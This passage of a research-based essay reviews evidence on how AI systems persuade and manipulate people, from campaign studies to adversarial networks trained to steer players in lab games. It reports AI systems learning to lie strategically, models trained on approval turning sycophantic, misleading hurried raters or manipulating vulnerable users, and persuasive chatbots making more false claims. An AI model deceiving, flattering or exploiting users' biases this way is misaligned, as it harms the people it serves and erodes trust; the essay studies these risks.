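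Modern election campaigns seem to persuade very few people. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on canvassing, phone calls, mail and other contact in American elections. Their best estimate was that contact had no effect on which candidate people chose in a general election. Contact long before the election sometimes changed people's preferences, but the change had faded by election day. Campaigns had more effect in primaries and on ballot measures, where voters can't rely on party labels.

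Advertising also has small average effects. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck (2020) tested 49 political advertisements on about 34,000 people. On average, an advertisement changed opinions of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. In a study of 288 consumer brands, Bradley Shapiro, Günter Hitsch and Anna Tuchman (2021) estimated that doubling television advertising would raise a typical brand's sales by about 1%.

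Mercier adds that an advertisement can be profitable without fooling anyone. If two toothpastes are practically identical, a shopper loses nothing by buying the one with the nicer advertisement, and the company gains a sale. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* accepts this but objects that responding to small cues leaves people open to manipulation.

The evidence from campaigns is a poor guide to how much a conversation can persuade someone. Most campaign messages are short, and voters usually know the candidates' parties. Scientific American reports that chatbots moved Americans by a couple of percentage points towards Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, more than researchers would expect from campaign advertisements. The largest change was among 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics. This fits Kalla and Broockman's finding that people are easier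 to persuade when they have less information. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports another experiment, in which 48% of people who initially opposed a position supported it after talking to an AI.

Researchers pay participants to listen, but Simon argues that outside experiments, the hard part is getting people's attention. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, a campaign using language models would pay $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 by traditional methods. By that estimate, AI makes campaigning cheaper but does not transform it. Getting attention is less of a problem for a chatbot that people already consult every day.

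### Where the checks fail against an AI

People can check a claim only against what they already know, and they often miss false claims in conversations with AI. Judging an argument doesn't help them if they can't check the facts it rests on.

People judge a source's competence partly by how well it writes. This used to work because a clear, detailed text took knowledge and effort to produce. Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert studied job applications on Freelancer.com in *Making Talk Cheap* (2025). Before language models became widely available, employers were willing to pay more for workers who tailored their applications to the job, but afterwards they were not. In their model of a market where applications no longer reveal ability, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

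Reputation also helps people judge whether to trust a source, but only if liars have something to lose. Suppose a mechanic could gain $300 by inventing a fault in a customer's car, but would lose $1,000 in future business if she found out. Cheating is profitable only if the chance of discovery is below 30%. Someone who can open a new account for free loses no future business, so cheating is profitable however likely discovery is. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) showed that when people can change names freely, others have to distrust newcomers, including honest ones.

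A company that sells a well-known chatbot has a reputation to protect, and a persuader that talks to thousands of people has more people who could expose it. But users may not know which operator wrote the chatbot's hidden instructions, and each user sees only their own conversation, so a shopper can't tell that the chatbot is recommending the same book to everybody.

Users may also have no reason to look for a motive. According to Walsh, people consider AI better informed, less biased and less intent on persuasion than humans. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, the psychologist Jacob Teeny gives the example of someone who asks a chatbot about dinner and learns that the dish is a presidential candidate's favourite.

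People become more resistant to persuasion when they suspect a motive. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased. But the researchers had told it to argue for the consensus among academic economists and not to deceive anyone, so the suspicion made people less willing to accept what was probably good information.

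People are poor at detecting lies from how the speaker behaves. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo, 2006) combined results from over 24,000 people who had judged, without special training or equipment, whether others were lying. These people correctly identified 47% of lies and 61% of true statements, an average of 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. Since they also called 39% of true statements lies, they were only about 1.2 times as likely to call a statement a lie when it was one as when it was true. Someone who thinks a statement is 50% likely to be a lie should become only 55% sure after such a verdict.

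A text chatbot has no face or voice that could reveal a lie, but people lose little protection as a result. Hee Sun Park and colleagues (2002) asked students how they had discovered a recent lie. Most had learned of it afterwards, from other people, physical evidence or a confession, and fewer than 2% had relied only on how the liar behaved at the time. A lie told in a private chat is harder to discover afterwards, because no one else saw it and the user may never look for evidence.

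### Arguing less with a machine

A listener who argues back tests the speaker's case and recalls reasons for her own view. People may do less of this when they think they are talking to a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments that Tomaino and Jung published in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. The researchers told some that their partner was an AI and others that it was another participant. A language model wrote the replies in both cases and tried to persuade each participant of the opposite view.

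People who thought they were talking to an AI disagreed less openly, used fewer words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position. They were also persuaded more. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than humans, often because they thought it had no real opinions or that its position was hard-coded. Tomaino suggests that people enjoy changing another person's mind and see little point in arguing with something whose position is fixed.

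He and Jung tested this explanation in three ways. When they told participants that the AI could be persuaded, people argued more and the AI's advantage shrank. The same happened when they gave participants the goal of persuading their partner. When participants received a message they could not answer, the AI label again lost its relative advantage.

These tests support the explanation more strongly than the difference between labels alone would. But they don't isolate the effect of arguing, because the model responded to what people wrote, so participants who argued more may have received different replies. Tomaino's account gives the direction of the effects but not their size. People may also defend an opinion about exercise less firmly than a political one.

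Other studies have not found the same advantage for AI. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* had 955 people discuss a conspiracy theory or another unfounded belief with a language model. The conversations reduced their confidence in the belief by about the same amount whether the researchers described the model as an AI tool or a human expert. People may argue less with an expert than with another participant, which could explain why the labels made no difference.

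*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* is harder to reconcile with Tomaino's explanation. Participants found a partner labelled as an AI less neutral and more threatening to their freedom to decide than one labelled as human, and they did not argue with it significantly less. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* also cites work by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive.

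*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* found that people who believed they had debated an AI had 37% higher odds of moving towards their opponent's view. They guessed who their opponent was after the debate, so losing the argument may have influenced their guess. People might find it easier to admit losing to a machine than to a person.

People don't always argue less with an AI, and when they do, it may be mainly on topics that matter little to them. People defend their existing views whether or not those views are right, so arguing less makes them easier to correct as well as easier to mislead.

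A chatbot may not weigh a user's objections fairly. MIT Sloan describes a study of consultants at Boston Consulting Group who tried to check a language model's advice on a business case. The model argued more forcefully for its answer the more they challenged it. The division of labour that Mercier describes stops working when one side can keep producing new arguments but doesn't change its position in response to objections. The consultants would have learned more by checking the facts elsewhere.

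### Whether vigilance can adapt

An evolutionary mismatch occurs when a trait that was useful in past conditions becomes harmful in new ones. A taste for sugar helped people when sweet food was rare, but it makes many people ill now that sweet food is cheap. Persuasion may involve a similar mismatch. For most of human history, people heard claims mainly from those they knew and would meet again, whose knowledge and interests they could observe. If epistemic vigilance relies on those conditions, it might fail against a fluent stranger, such as an AI, with no known history or visible motive.

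People can learn which cues to trust. They have already had to deal with print, advertising and telephone calls from strangers, none of which existed when humans evolved. Employers on Freelancer.com stopped paying extra for tailored applications once those applications became easy to produce. In an experiment by Fisher and colleagues, people who knew more about AI moved slightly less towards a biased chatbot's side, although they may have differed in other ways too.

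People who learn to ignore an unreliable cue may still lack a better one. In Galdin and Silbert's model, employers know that applications no longer reveal ability, but they still hire worse workers than before.

People also need to find out when they have been wrong. The employers could see how well the people they hired performed, but chatbot users often get none of the quick feedback that Klein and Kahneman consider necessary for reliable intuition.

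Direct evidence on whether people learn is limited. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compared how often persuaders succeeded when they argued for true and false answers:

| Persuader | Trials | Success with the true answer | Success with the false answer | Average confidence beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | First | 82% | 60% | 90% |
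| Language model | Final | 81% | 78% | 47% |
| Human | First | 51% | 43% | 86% |
| Human | Final | 65% | 33% | 89% |

With language models, the gap between true and false answers had almost disappeared by the final trials, when learning should have widened it. But people also began those trials much less sure of their own answers, so they had less knowledge to help them resist a false one. The figures for first trials with human persuaders come from only 56 cases and could easily be due to chance.

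Experience with an honest AI may not help people guard against being misled. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that conversations in which a chatbot corrected people's false beliefs did not give them a lasting ability to recognise misinformation themselves.

A better experiment would have people talk repeatedly over several months to AI advisers, some honest and some misleading. Researchers would tell a randomly chosen group afterwards which claims had been false, then test everyone on new topics. If the people who were told still believed as many false claims as before, that would support the mismatch argument. If they believed fewer false claims but as many true ones, their vigilance would have adapted. If they believed less of everything, they would have become more distrustful without becoming better judges. The advisers would also need to change their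 methods during the study, because a real persuader can learn from its failures too.

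## How an AI system can learn a person's weaknesses

An AI system can discover what persuades people without anyone telling it what a cognitive bias is. A shopping chatbot, for example, could open half of its conversations with one sentence and half with another, so that 5,000 people read each. If 10% of the first group and 12% of the second buy the promoted product, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in 700 tries. The system can then drop the weaker sentence and test a new one against the winner. Its operator may never learn whether the better sentence works because of anchoring, flattery or a useful fact.

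Trial and error on real people is slow, and most of a system's attempts will fail. Researchers have studied several shortcuts, and the most direct is to practise on a model of people.

### Practising on simulated people

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) built such a system, which they call an adversary, for three laboratory games.

They began by fitting a neural network to the choices people made when nobody was steering them. The network was recurrent, which means that it keeps a running summary of what has happened to a player so far. After each round it takes in what the player did and what the player received, updates the summary and gives a probability for each possible next choice. Training adjusts the network's parameters, written Θ, to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

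L(Θ) = −Σₙ Σₜ log πₜⁿ(aₜⁿ)

Here aₜⁿ is the choice that person n made in round t, and πₜⁿ(aₜⁿ) is the probability the network had assigned to that choice. Every human choice adds a penalty, which is larger when the network had assigned that choice a lower probability. The penalty is 0.22 for a choice assigned a probability of 80%, 0.69 for one assigned 50%, and 2.30 for one assigned 10%.

Dezfouli and colleagues then froze this network and used it in place of a human player while they trained the adversary by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns to favour those that earn reward. In two of the games, the adversary had access to the network's running summary. It chose what the simulated player would see or win next, and earned reward when the player's behaviour matched its goal. Because it was trained to maximise its total reward over the whole game, it could learn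 to give up some reward early for a larger gain later.

Finally, they let the trained adversary play against people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for pay.

The adversary practised on a network that simulated human players, because training on people would have been too slow. In the simplest game, the network had learned from 484 people, and the adversary trained against it for up to 900,000 steps under each of 18 combinations of settings. With human players, a single run of that length would have taken 9,000 people playing 100 rounds each.

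### Three games against an adversary

In the first game, people chose between two squares on a screen 100 times and saw a smiling face when they won a cent. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay. Its goal was to get people to choose one target square, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each. People chose the target square 70% of the time.

People can come to favor one of two equally rewarded squares because they see only the rewards on the square they choose. Suppose a woman is 90% likely to choose the left square in half of the rounds and equally likely to choose either square in the other half. If the adversary puts all the rewards for both squares in the rounds when she will probably choose left, then over 100 rounds she finds, on average, 22.5 rewards in 70 choices of left and 2.5 in 30 choices of right. The left square seems to give rewards about four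 times as often.

Dezfouli and colleagues simulated more games and found that the adversary used several tactics. It often started with a run of rewards on the target square. Once the player settled there, it used up the other square's rewards while the player was choosing the target, and rewarded the target only now and then, which was enough to keep the player choosing it. If the player strayed, it briefly put more rewards on the target. Some simulated players tended to try the other square once, win nothing and go straight back, so the adversary put a reward on that square just after they left it.

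These people may have been rational. An ideal reasoner who assumed that her behaviour did not affect the rewards would also have concluded that the target square was better. Each piece of feedback was accurate but the sample was misleading, as it was for the buyer whose seller mentioned only the favourable trials. Still, the adversary used no arguments or claims, so the experiment does show that a machine can learn to steer people without them.

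The adversary's success depended on having the right model. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained one against Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a running estimate of what each option pays and usually chooses the better one. They then swapped the opponents in simulation:

| Adversary trained to steer | Tested on | Choices of the target square |
|---|---|---|
| Model of humans | Model of humans | 76.4% |
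| Model of humans | Real people | 70% |
| Model of humans | Model of Q-learning | 55.2% |
| Q-learning | Q-learning | 73.4% |
| Q-learning | Model of humans | 58.1% |

A strategy tuned to the textbook account of learning barely beat chance when used on the model of humans. People must therefore have habits that the textbook account leaves out, and the network learned enough of them to be useful without anyone identifying them first.

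The second game tested self-control. People saw 350 shapes and had to press the space bar for most of them but hold back for a rare type that made up one in ten. The adversary could only change the order of the shapes, and it received no information about how a particular person was doing. People made 11.7 errors on average with its order and 9.5 with a random one. The adversary put more of the rare shapes towards the end, where people in the training data had made more mistakes, but spread them out enough that players did not become alert. The effect is small, but the adversary achieved it using only a pattern it had learned from other people's mistakes.

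The third game involved trust. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units of money worth a cent each and could send any part of it to the adversary, who played the partner. The experimenters tripled whatever the person sent, and the adversary returned none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of it. In games with random repayments, people had invested more after their partner repaid a larger share.

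The adversary trained to earn as much as possible exploited this pattern. It repaid generously in the early rounds, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last. If someone sent very little at the start, it gave back up to three-quarters of the tripled sum to encourage them. A person who sends all 20 units and gets back three-quarters of the 60 has 45, which is a good reason to send everything again. If the partner then keeps everything, she ends that round with nothing. Nobody had programmed this strategy into the adversary, though human swindlers have long paid out early to draw in larger sums.

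Dezfouli and colleagues also trained a version to leave both players with equal totals, and it narrowed the gap. *Cognitive Exoskeleton* (2025) used the same two-step design to train a system that gives people visual feedback meant to help them think.

### Competing to steer choices

*From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) introduced the game with the two squares and announced a competition to test whether quantitative models of choice could steer people better than psychological rules of thumb. It defined choice engineering as the use of such models. There are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ ways to assign the rewards in advance, so an engineer needs a model to search them.

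In simulations, the success of a reward schedule depended heavily on the model of the learner behind it. A schedule built on the correct model of a simulated Q-learner, and adjusted after every choice, led it to choose the target option 70% of the time. A schedule built on a different model of human choice achieved 52%, and a simple rule of thumb, which put the target's rewards first and the other option's last, achieved 55%.

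The organisers tested the entries on 3,521 people, and a rule that two scientists had designed by hand won. As Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) describe in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, the rule rewarded every second choice of the target, then every third, then every fourth, so that players could discover a pattern and feel that they understood it. If they tried the other option, the pattern paused until they came back. People chose the target 69.8% of the time. According to *Behind RaCaS*, an account by one of the designers, the idea came from testing earlier schedules on colleagues, who kept saying that they had worked out the logic.

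The rule also hurt the players, who won no more than they would have by choosing at random. Those who split their choices fairly evenly found 28 of the 50 rewards on average, compared with 24.6 for the rest.

A strategy based on a good human guess about psychology thus did as well as the adversary that Dezfouli and colleagues trained, although the two were tested on different groups of people. Machine learning did not find a deeper weakness in this task than psychologists could. Its advantage is that the same procedure worked in three different games without a new insight for each.

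Some people are easier to steer than others, and it may be possible to identify them in advance. In *Attractor Inversion* (2026), George, Iyer and colleagues fitted networks with only four internal units, small enough to analyse, to behaviour in two tasks. They looked for fixed points, the levels at which a player's preference would settle if the same event kept happening. For unrewarded choices, the fixed point was −0.24 in ordinary play and +1.11 under an adversary. If those figures are log odds of choosing the option, the preference settled at 44% in ordinary play and 75% under the adversary. The adversary had apparently taught people to keep choosing an option that went unrewarded.

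Each person's fixed point in ordinary play predicted how susceptible they were (r = −0.60), and the 36% who resisted had begun close to indifferent. Part of that correlation may be an artefact. If susceptibility means the change from a person's starting level, anyone whose starting level was underestimated by chance will also seem to have changed more. George and colleagues propose fitting such a network to a service's records of user behaviour and checking for shifts outside the normal range. An operator could use the same measurement to find easy targets.

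### Learning when to lie

*Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) studied a task closer to taking advice than choosing squares is, using an AI assistant that learned how people's trust changes and used this to mislead them. Seventy-five students in teams of three answered 25 rounds of trivia questions. In each round, the AI also gave an answer, and the students discussed the question and divided points among themselves and the AI according to whose answer they trusted. The team's score was the number of points that went to correct answers.

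One of the two models of trust fits in a line. If the AI has been right s times and wrong f times, average trust in it is

(1 + a·s) / (2 + a·s + b·f)

where a and b measure how strongly successes and failures count. With eight successes, two failures and both weights at 1, trust is 75%. If each failure counts three times as much, it falls to 56%. The other model was a neural network, which predicted how people would divide their points more accurately.

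For the first ten rounds, the AI was right 75% of the time. For the remaining 15, it used one of the models to plan when to lie, since each lie could lose the team points but would also reduce the trust that later lies depended on. When it lied, it sided with the team's best player so far if that player was wrong. Both versions harmed the teams. People did trust the AI less as they saw it fail more. They could see these failures because the game revealed the correct answer after every round, which is feedback that chatbot users rarely get.

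### Training on approval

A system can also learn to please people without anyone trying to make it persuasive. Developers commonly show people two replies to the same question and ask which is better. They train a reward model to predict these judgements, then train the chatbot to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Some developers also use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users.

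This teaches accuracy only to the extent that the people giving ratings can recognise it. Take a user who holds a mistaken belief. When she can check a reply, she approves of it if it is correct and not otherwise. When she can't check, she approves of 90% of replies that agree with her and 50% of those that don't. Her approval rates depend on how often she can check:

| Answers she can check | Always accurate | Always agreeing with her | Accurate only where she can check |
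|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 54% | 94% |
| 20% | 60% | 72% | 92% |

When she can check fewer than about 29% of answers, agreeing with her earns more reward than being accurate. But in both rows the best strategy is to be accurate where she would notice an error and agreeable everywhere else, and a system that can tell the two situations apart will be rewarded for doing so.

Training can also turn raters' slight preference into a strong tendency in the chatbot. Suppose raters choose the agreeing reply 55% of the time. A standard reward model will score that reply higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. Training usually includes a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the chatbot's original behaviour. Under that penalty, the best policy multiplies the odds of the agreeing reply by e^(0.2/β). If β is 0.1, the odds rise more than sevenfold, and a chatbot that agreed half of the time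 will agree 88% of the time.

The early evidence comes from models that developers have long since replaced. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) analysed about 15,000 human comparisons and found that agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which reply people preferred. The paper also tested the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 on common misconceptions. The reward model scored a well-written reply that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections with a helpful explanation did much better, but on the hardest misconceptions the false reply still scored higher nearly half of the time. Training the chatbot with this reward model increased some kinds of sycophancy and reduced others, and the chatbot was already sycophantic beforehand, so training for approval can't be the only cause.

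Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people between three and ten minutes to judge a model's answers. After training on human approval, the model convinced people more often but was not right more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for questions about long texts and by 18 for computer programs. Without being asked to mislead, the model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to write programs whose faults were harder to find. It adapted its arguments to what a hurried reader could check, rather than using flattery.

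Williams and colleagues (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users in settings such as therapy and travel booking, and made a few of the users easy to manipulate. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating the others properly. One model encouraged harmful habits in users who welcomed encouragement. Standard tests for sycophancy mostly failed to detect the problem because they did not include the kind of user the models had learned to manipulate. Filtering the training data with another AI helped in some cases, but in others it led to subtler manipulation. The simulated users were language models whose responses were decided by the researchers, so the study shows that training on user approval can produce manipulation, but not how many real people would reward it.

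In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT so flattering that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had weakened the signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before the release, some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the company had also run a trial to see whether users liked the replies. They seemed to, and OpenAI released the update.

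In *Moloch's Bargain*, Batu El and James Zou (2025) trained models to compete for sales, votes and attention from simulated audiences. In one case, a 6.3% rise in sales came with 14% more deceptive marketing, and in another, a 4.9% gain in votes came with 22% more disinformation, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that, as in the example above, training increases sycophancy when, among the replies a model already tends to write, those that agree with the user score higher on average. The paper proposes subtracting just enough reward from agreeing replies to cancel the increase, but this requires a reliable way to recognise when a reply is merely agreeing.

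A developer who wants a persuasive AI can optimize its replies for persuasion instead of approval. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) did this by using a reward model to choose the most persuasive of several replies.

### Tailoring messages to one person

A system can learn from thousands of people which message works on average. Personalisation means adapting the message to what the system knows about one person. That information may come from earlier conversations or from a profile with the person's age, politics or personality. Staab and colleagues (2023) found that the best language model they tested could guess attributes such as location, age and sex from people's Reddit comments with about 85% accuracy. In many countries, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI assistant since December 2025 to help choose which advertisements they see.

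Knowing someone's traits helps a persuader only if different messages work best on different people. Suppose one message moves half of the population by 12 points and the other half by 8, and a second message does the reverse. Sending everyone the same message moves them by 10 points on average. Sending each person the message that works better on them would raise the average to 12.

However, the persuader has to guess which half each person belongs to. Peters and Matz (2024) had language models estimate people's personalities from their Facebook posts, and the estimates had an average correlation of 0.29 with the people's own questionnaire answers. If traits follow a bell curve, estimates that accurate put someone on the correct side of the average about 59% of the time. If guesses are right 60% of the time, matching moves people by 10.4 points in the example, and the gain of 0.4 points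 is very hard to detect. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, an experiment would need about 61,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

This partly explains why studies disagree. Sandra Matz and colleagues (2017) showed Facebook advertisements for beauty products to women whose "likes" suggested that they were extraverted or introverted. The advertisement for extraverts showed women dancing with other people, and the one for introverts praised understated beauty. Matching the advertisement to the woman's personality produced about 50% more purchases than mismatching it. Personalisation looks more effective when matched messages are compared with mismatched ones than when they are compared with a single message for everybody. In the example above, matched messages beat mismatched ones by 4 points but beat a single message by only 2. Eckles, Gordon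 and Johnson (2018) made the more basic objection that Facebook's own software decides which members of an audience see an advertisement, so the groups may have differed in more than whether the advertisement matched their personality.

In 2024 Matz and another group of colleagues had ChatGPT write the messages, on subjects from phones to climate policy. People tended to find a message more persuasive when it suited their personality, political views or moral values, though this did not hold for every trait. Most of these results are ratings of how persuasive a message seemed, and people may like a message that sounds like them without changing their minds.

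*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, measured opinions directly in an experiment where 900 participants each debated a human or GPT-4. Some opponents were given the participant's age, sex, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. With this information, GPT-4 had 81% higher odds than a human opponent of increasing the participant's agreement with its position. Without it, the advantage was 21% and not statistically significant. These two results may not differ, because the confidence interval for the first ran from 26% to 161%, though journalists often took them as proof that personalisation works.

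Larger experiments have found smaller effects from personalisation. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) showed 8,587 Americans political messages from GPT-4, some of them tailored to the reader's demographic details and politics. The tailored messages did not change opinions significantly more than generic ones. Personal details also made almost no difference in the Zurich team's covert test on Reddit, and Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) estimated a pooled effect of under one percentage point for several kinds of personalisation.

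Instead of asking a writer to guess which messages would work on whom, Tappin and colleagues (2023) tested a set of political messages on one group of people and used the results to choose messages for others, which worked better. On one of two issues, this was about 70% more effective than sending everyone the single best message, but sorting people by more than one characteristic didn't improve the results.

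These experiments mostly tested profiles, but a chatbot can learn something more useful from the conversation itself. If someone explains why she opposes a new tax, the chatbot can answer her objection without knowing her age or personality. The "unpersonalised" chatbots in debate experiments also responded to what people said, so comparing them with chatbots that had a profile can't show how much this kind of personalisation contributes. It is also the kind closest to rational persuasion, since a good teacher does the same.

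Knowledge of a user can also make a chatbot more sycophantic. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain et al., 2025) tested several models with and without two weeks of conversations collected from 38 people. A stored summary of the user produced the largest increases in agreement, including a 45% rise for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. With context, models also echoed people's political views more, but only when they could infer those views correctly. Memory and training for user approval may together produce personalised flattery even if the operator didn't design it.

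### What makes people hard to learn

The experiments in which machines learned to steer real people all used small games. Dezfouli and colleagues' players were choosing between squares or sending cents to a stranger, and had no views to defend and nobody to consult. The games also provided a clear result after every move and many moves in a row, which reinforcement learning needs. A conversation about immigration may produce only one measurable result, if the person agrees to answer a survey at the end, and the system can't tell which of its twenty replies was responsible.

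Models of people are also least reliable in the situations an adversary creates, because a network fitted to ordinary play is trained on few of them. Its predictions there may be wrong, and the adversary may learn to exploit the network's errors instead of people's. This may be one reason the adversary got the choice it wanted 76.4% of the time from simulated players but only 70% from real ones, although Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that differences between the groups of participants also played a part. They used very small networks to limit the problem, with only three internal units for the trust game. They suggest testing the adversary on people, refitting the network to the new data and repeating until the method works.

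A company with a popular chatbot could run that cycle continuously, without simulating anything it can measure in large numbers. Musaffar and colleagues describe data on human behaviour as scarce and expensive, which is true for a university team with 75 students but not for a service with millions of users. Such a service mostly records clicks, purchases, ratings and time spent, and seldom finds out what a user believes a month later. Its systems are therefore likely to become good at selling and at keeping people in conversation well before they become good at changing lasting beliefs.

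## What makes AI persuaders effective in experiments

Researchers have to vary an AI persuader's method at random to learn whether it succeeds by giving good reasons, telling falsehoods or exploiting biases, and they have now done so in several studies. The results suggest that an AI changes opinions most by making many factual claims, and that adding psychological tactics helps little. It is less clear why making many claims persuades people, but one possible reason is a cognitive bias.

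### Facts compared with other methods

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion before and after discussing it with one of 19 language models that tried to persuade them. A control group had no persuasive conversation. People could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. Models moved opinion 41% to 52% further in conversation than with a 200-word message written in advance.

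Each model received one of eight instructions at random. The basic instruction was only to be as persuasive as possible. Others were to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values, show that similar people agreed, or ask about the person's views at length before arguing, a technique called deep canvassing. Another was to present a lot of facts and evidence.

Telling the AI to use facts worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the basic instruction. Telling the AI to show that other people agreed, which uses social proof (one of Cialdini's six principles), was also less effective than telling it to use facts.

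Hackenburg and colleagues then had GPT-4o count the checkable claims in each conversation, and its counts closely matched those of human fact-checkers on a sample. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. The correlation was 0.76, but the plausible range was 0.05 to 0.99, so the strength of the relationship is very uncertain on this evidence alone. Across all conditions in the three experiments, the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect.

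The researchers also tried to train models to persuade. They used 56,283 conversations to build a reward model that predicted how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model picked one. Choosing replies this way added 2.3 points to the effect of freely available models but only 0.6 to that of commercial ones. The effect of a small version of Meta's Llama rose from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

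The number of claims can't explain most of that improvement. With the reward model choosing, the freely available models made only 1.15 more claims per conversation. At 0.3 points each, they would account for about a seventh of the 2.3 points. The reward model must also have selected for some other quality, but we can't tell from the number of claims whether that was clearer reasoning or a more effective trick.

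Two things people often fear had smaller effects. Giving models personal information about the participant added 0.43 points. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points, less than the 3.5-point gap between two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training.

### Speed and volume

If facts persuade people, an AI has an obvious advantage over a human because it can produce facts faster. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* tested this in experiments on British political issues, using commercial models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The researchers told every model to persuade with information. Participants talked by text to either an AI or a human, without being told which.

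The human persuaders were skilled and had a financial incentive to do well. One group was the top 87 of 1,154 entrants in a tournament. Another was 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and received about eight hours' pay to prepare. The third was 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations with the public. The most persuasive people in each group won prizes of up to £1,000.

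The AI moved opinion by about 13 points, compared with 8.3 for the debaters, 7.2 for the tournament's best performers, 6.9 for the canvassers and 4.7 for randomly chosen people. In the first two experiments, no individual human persuader had a larger estimated effect than the AI.

In 71% of their conversations, the humans reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or open questions than on information. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones in which they relied on information, and the AI's lead over them was 6 points.

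The researchers then tried to close the gap by coaching the debaters and restricting the AI. They gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They also made the AI write messages as short as a debater's and wait as long before sending them. The table compares each group with the unrestricted AI in the same experiment, so the debaters' deficit is a little larger than the averages above suggest. The claim counts for debaters are estimates based on the reported increase after coaching.

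| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Claims per conversation | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | 37 | – |
| Slowed AI | 55 | 92 | 12 | 4.2 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | about 5 | 4.1 |
| Debaters before coaching | 54 | 95 | about 3 | 6.0 |

The slowed AI was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. The debaters' own improvement after coaching was small enough to be chance.

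This is good evidence that the AI's advantage depends on how much it can write in a given time. It is weaker evidence that the number of claims explains the advantage, because the restriction changed the length, the delay and the number of claims together. Participants rated the slowed AI about 12 points lower out of 100 on how much it taught them and how strong its arguments were. But they also felt less understood and enjoyed the conversation less, by 6 to 7 points.

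Across all the groups, the number of claims explained 89% of the differences in persuasion. Yet the table shows that the slowed AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters and persuaded people no better. The debaters seem to have gained more from each claim, perhaps because they chose claims that suited the listener or explained them better. The number of claims therefore accounts for much of the AI's lead over humans, but other things matter too.

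### True and false claims

A claim doesn't have to be true to persuade someone. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI model with web search to check the claims in their conversations, and it rated 81% of them as more accurate than inaccurate. But the changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%.

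The researchers also used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive. These moved opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average. The AI made 22 claims in each, and 30% of them, or six to seven per conversation, were inaccurate. In an average conversation it made between five and six claims, of which 16%, or about one, were inaccurate.

The false claims may have been a side effect of making so many claims rather than a cause of the persuasion. Telling one model to invent information did not make it more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Better evidence is that, among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more false claims were not more persuasive. Training models to imitate successful conversations also made them more accurate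 by 4.9 percentage points but left their persuasiveness about the same.

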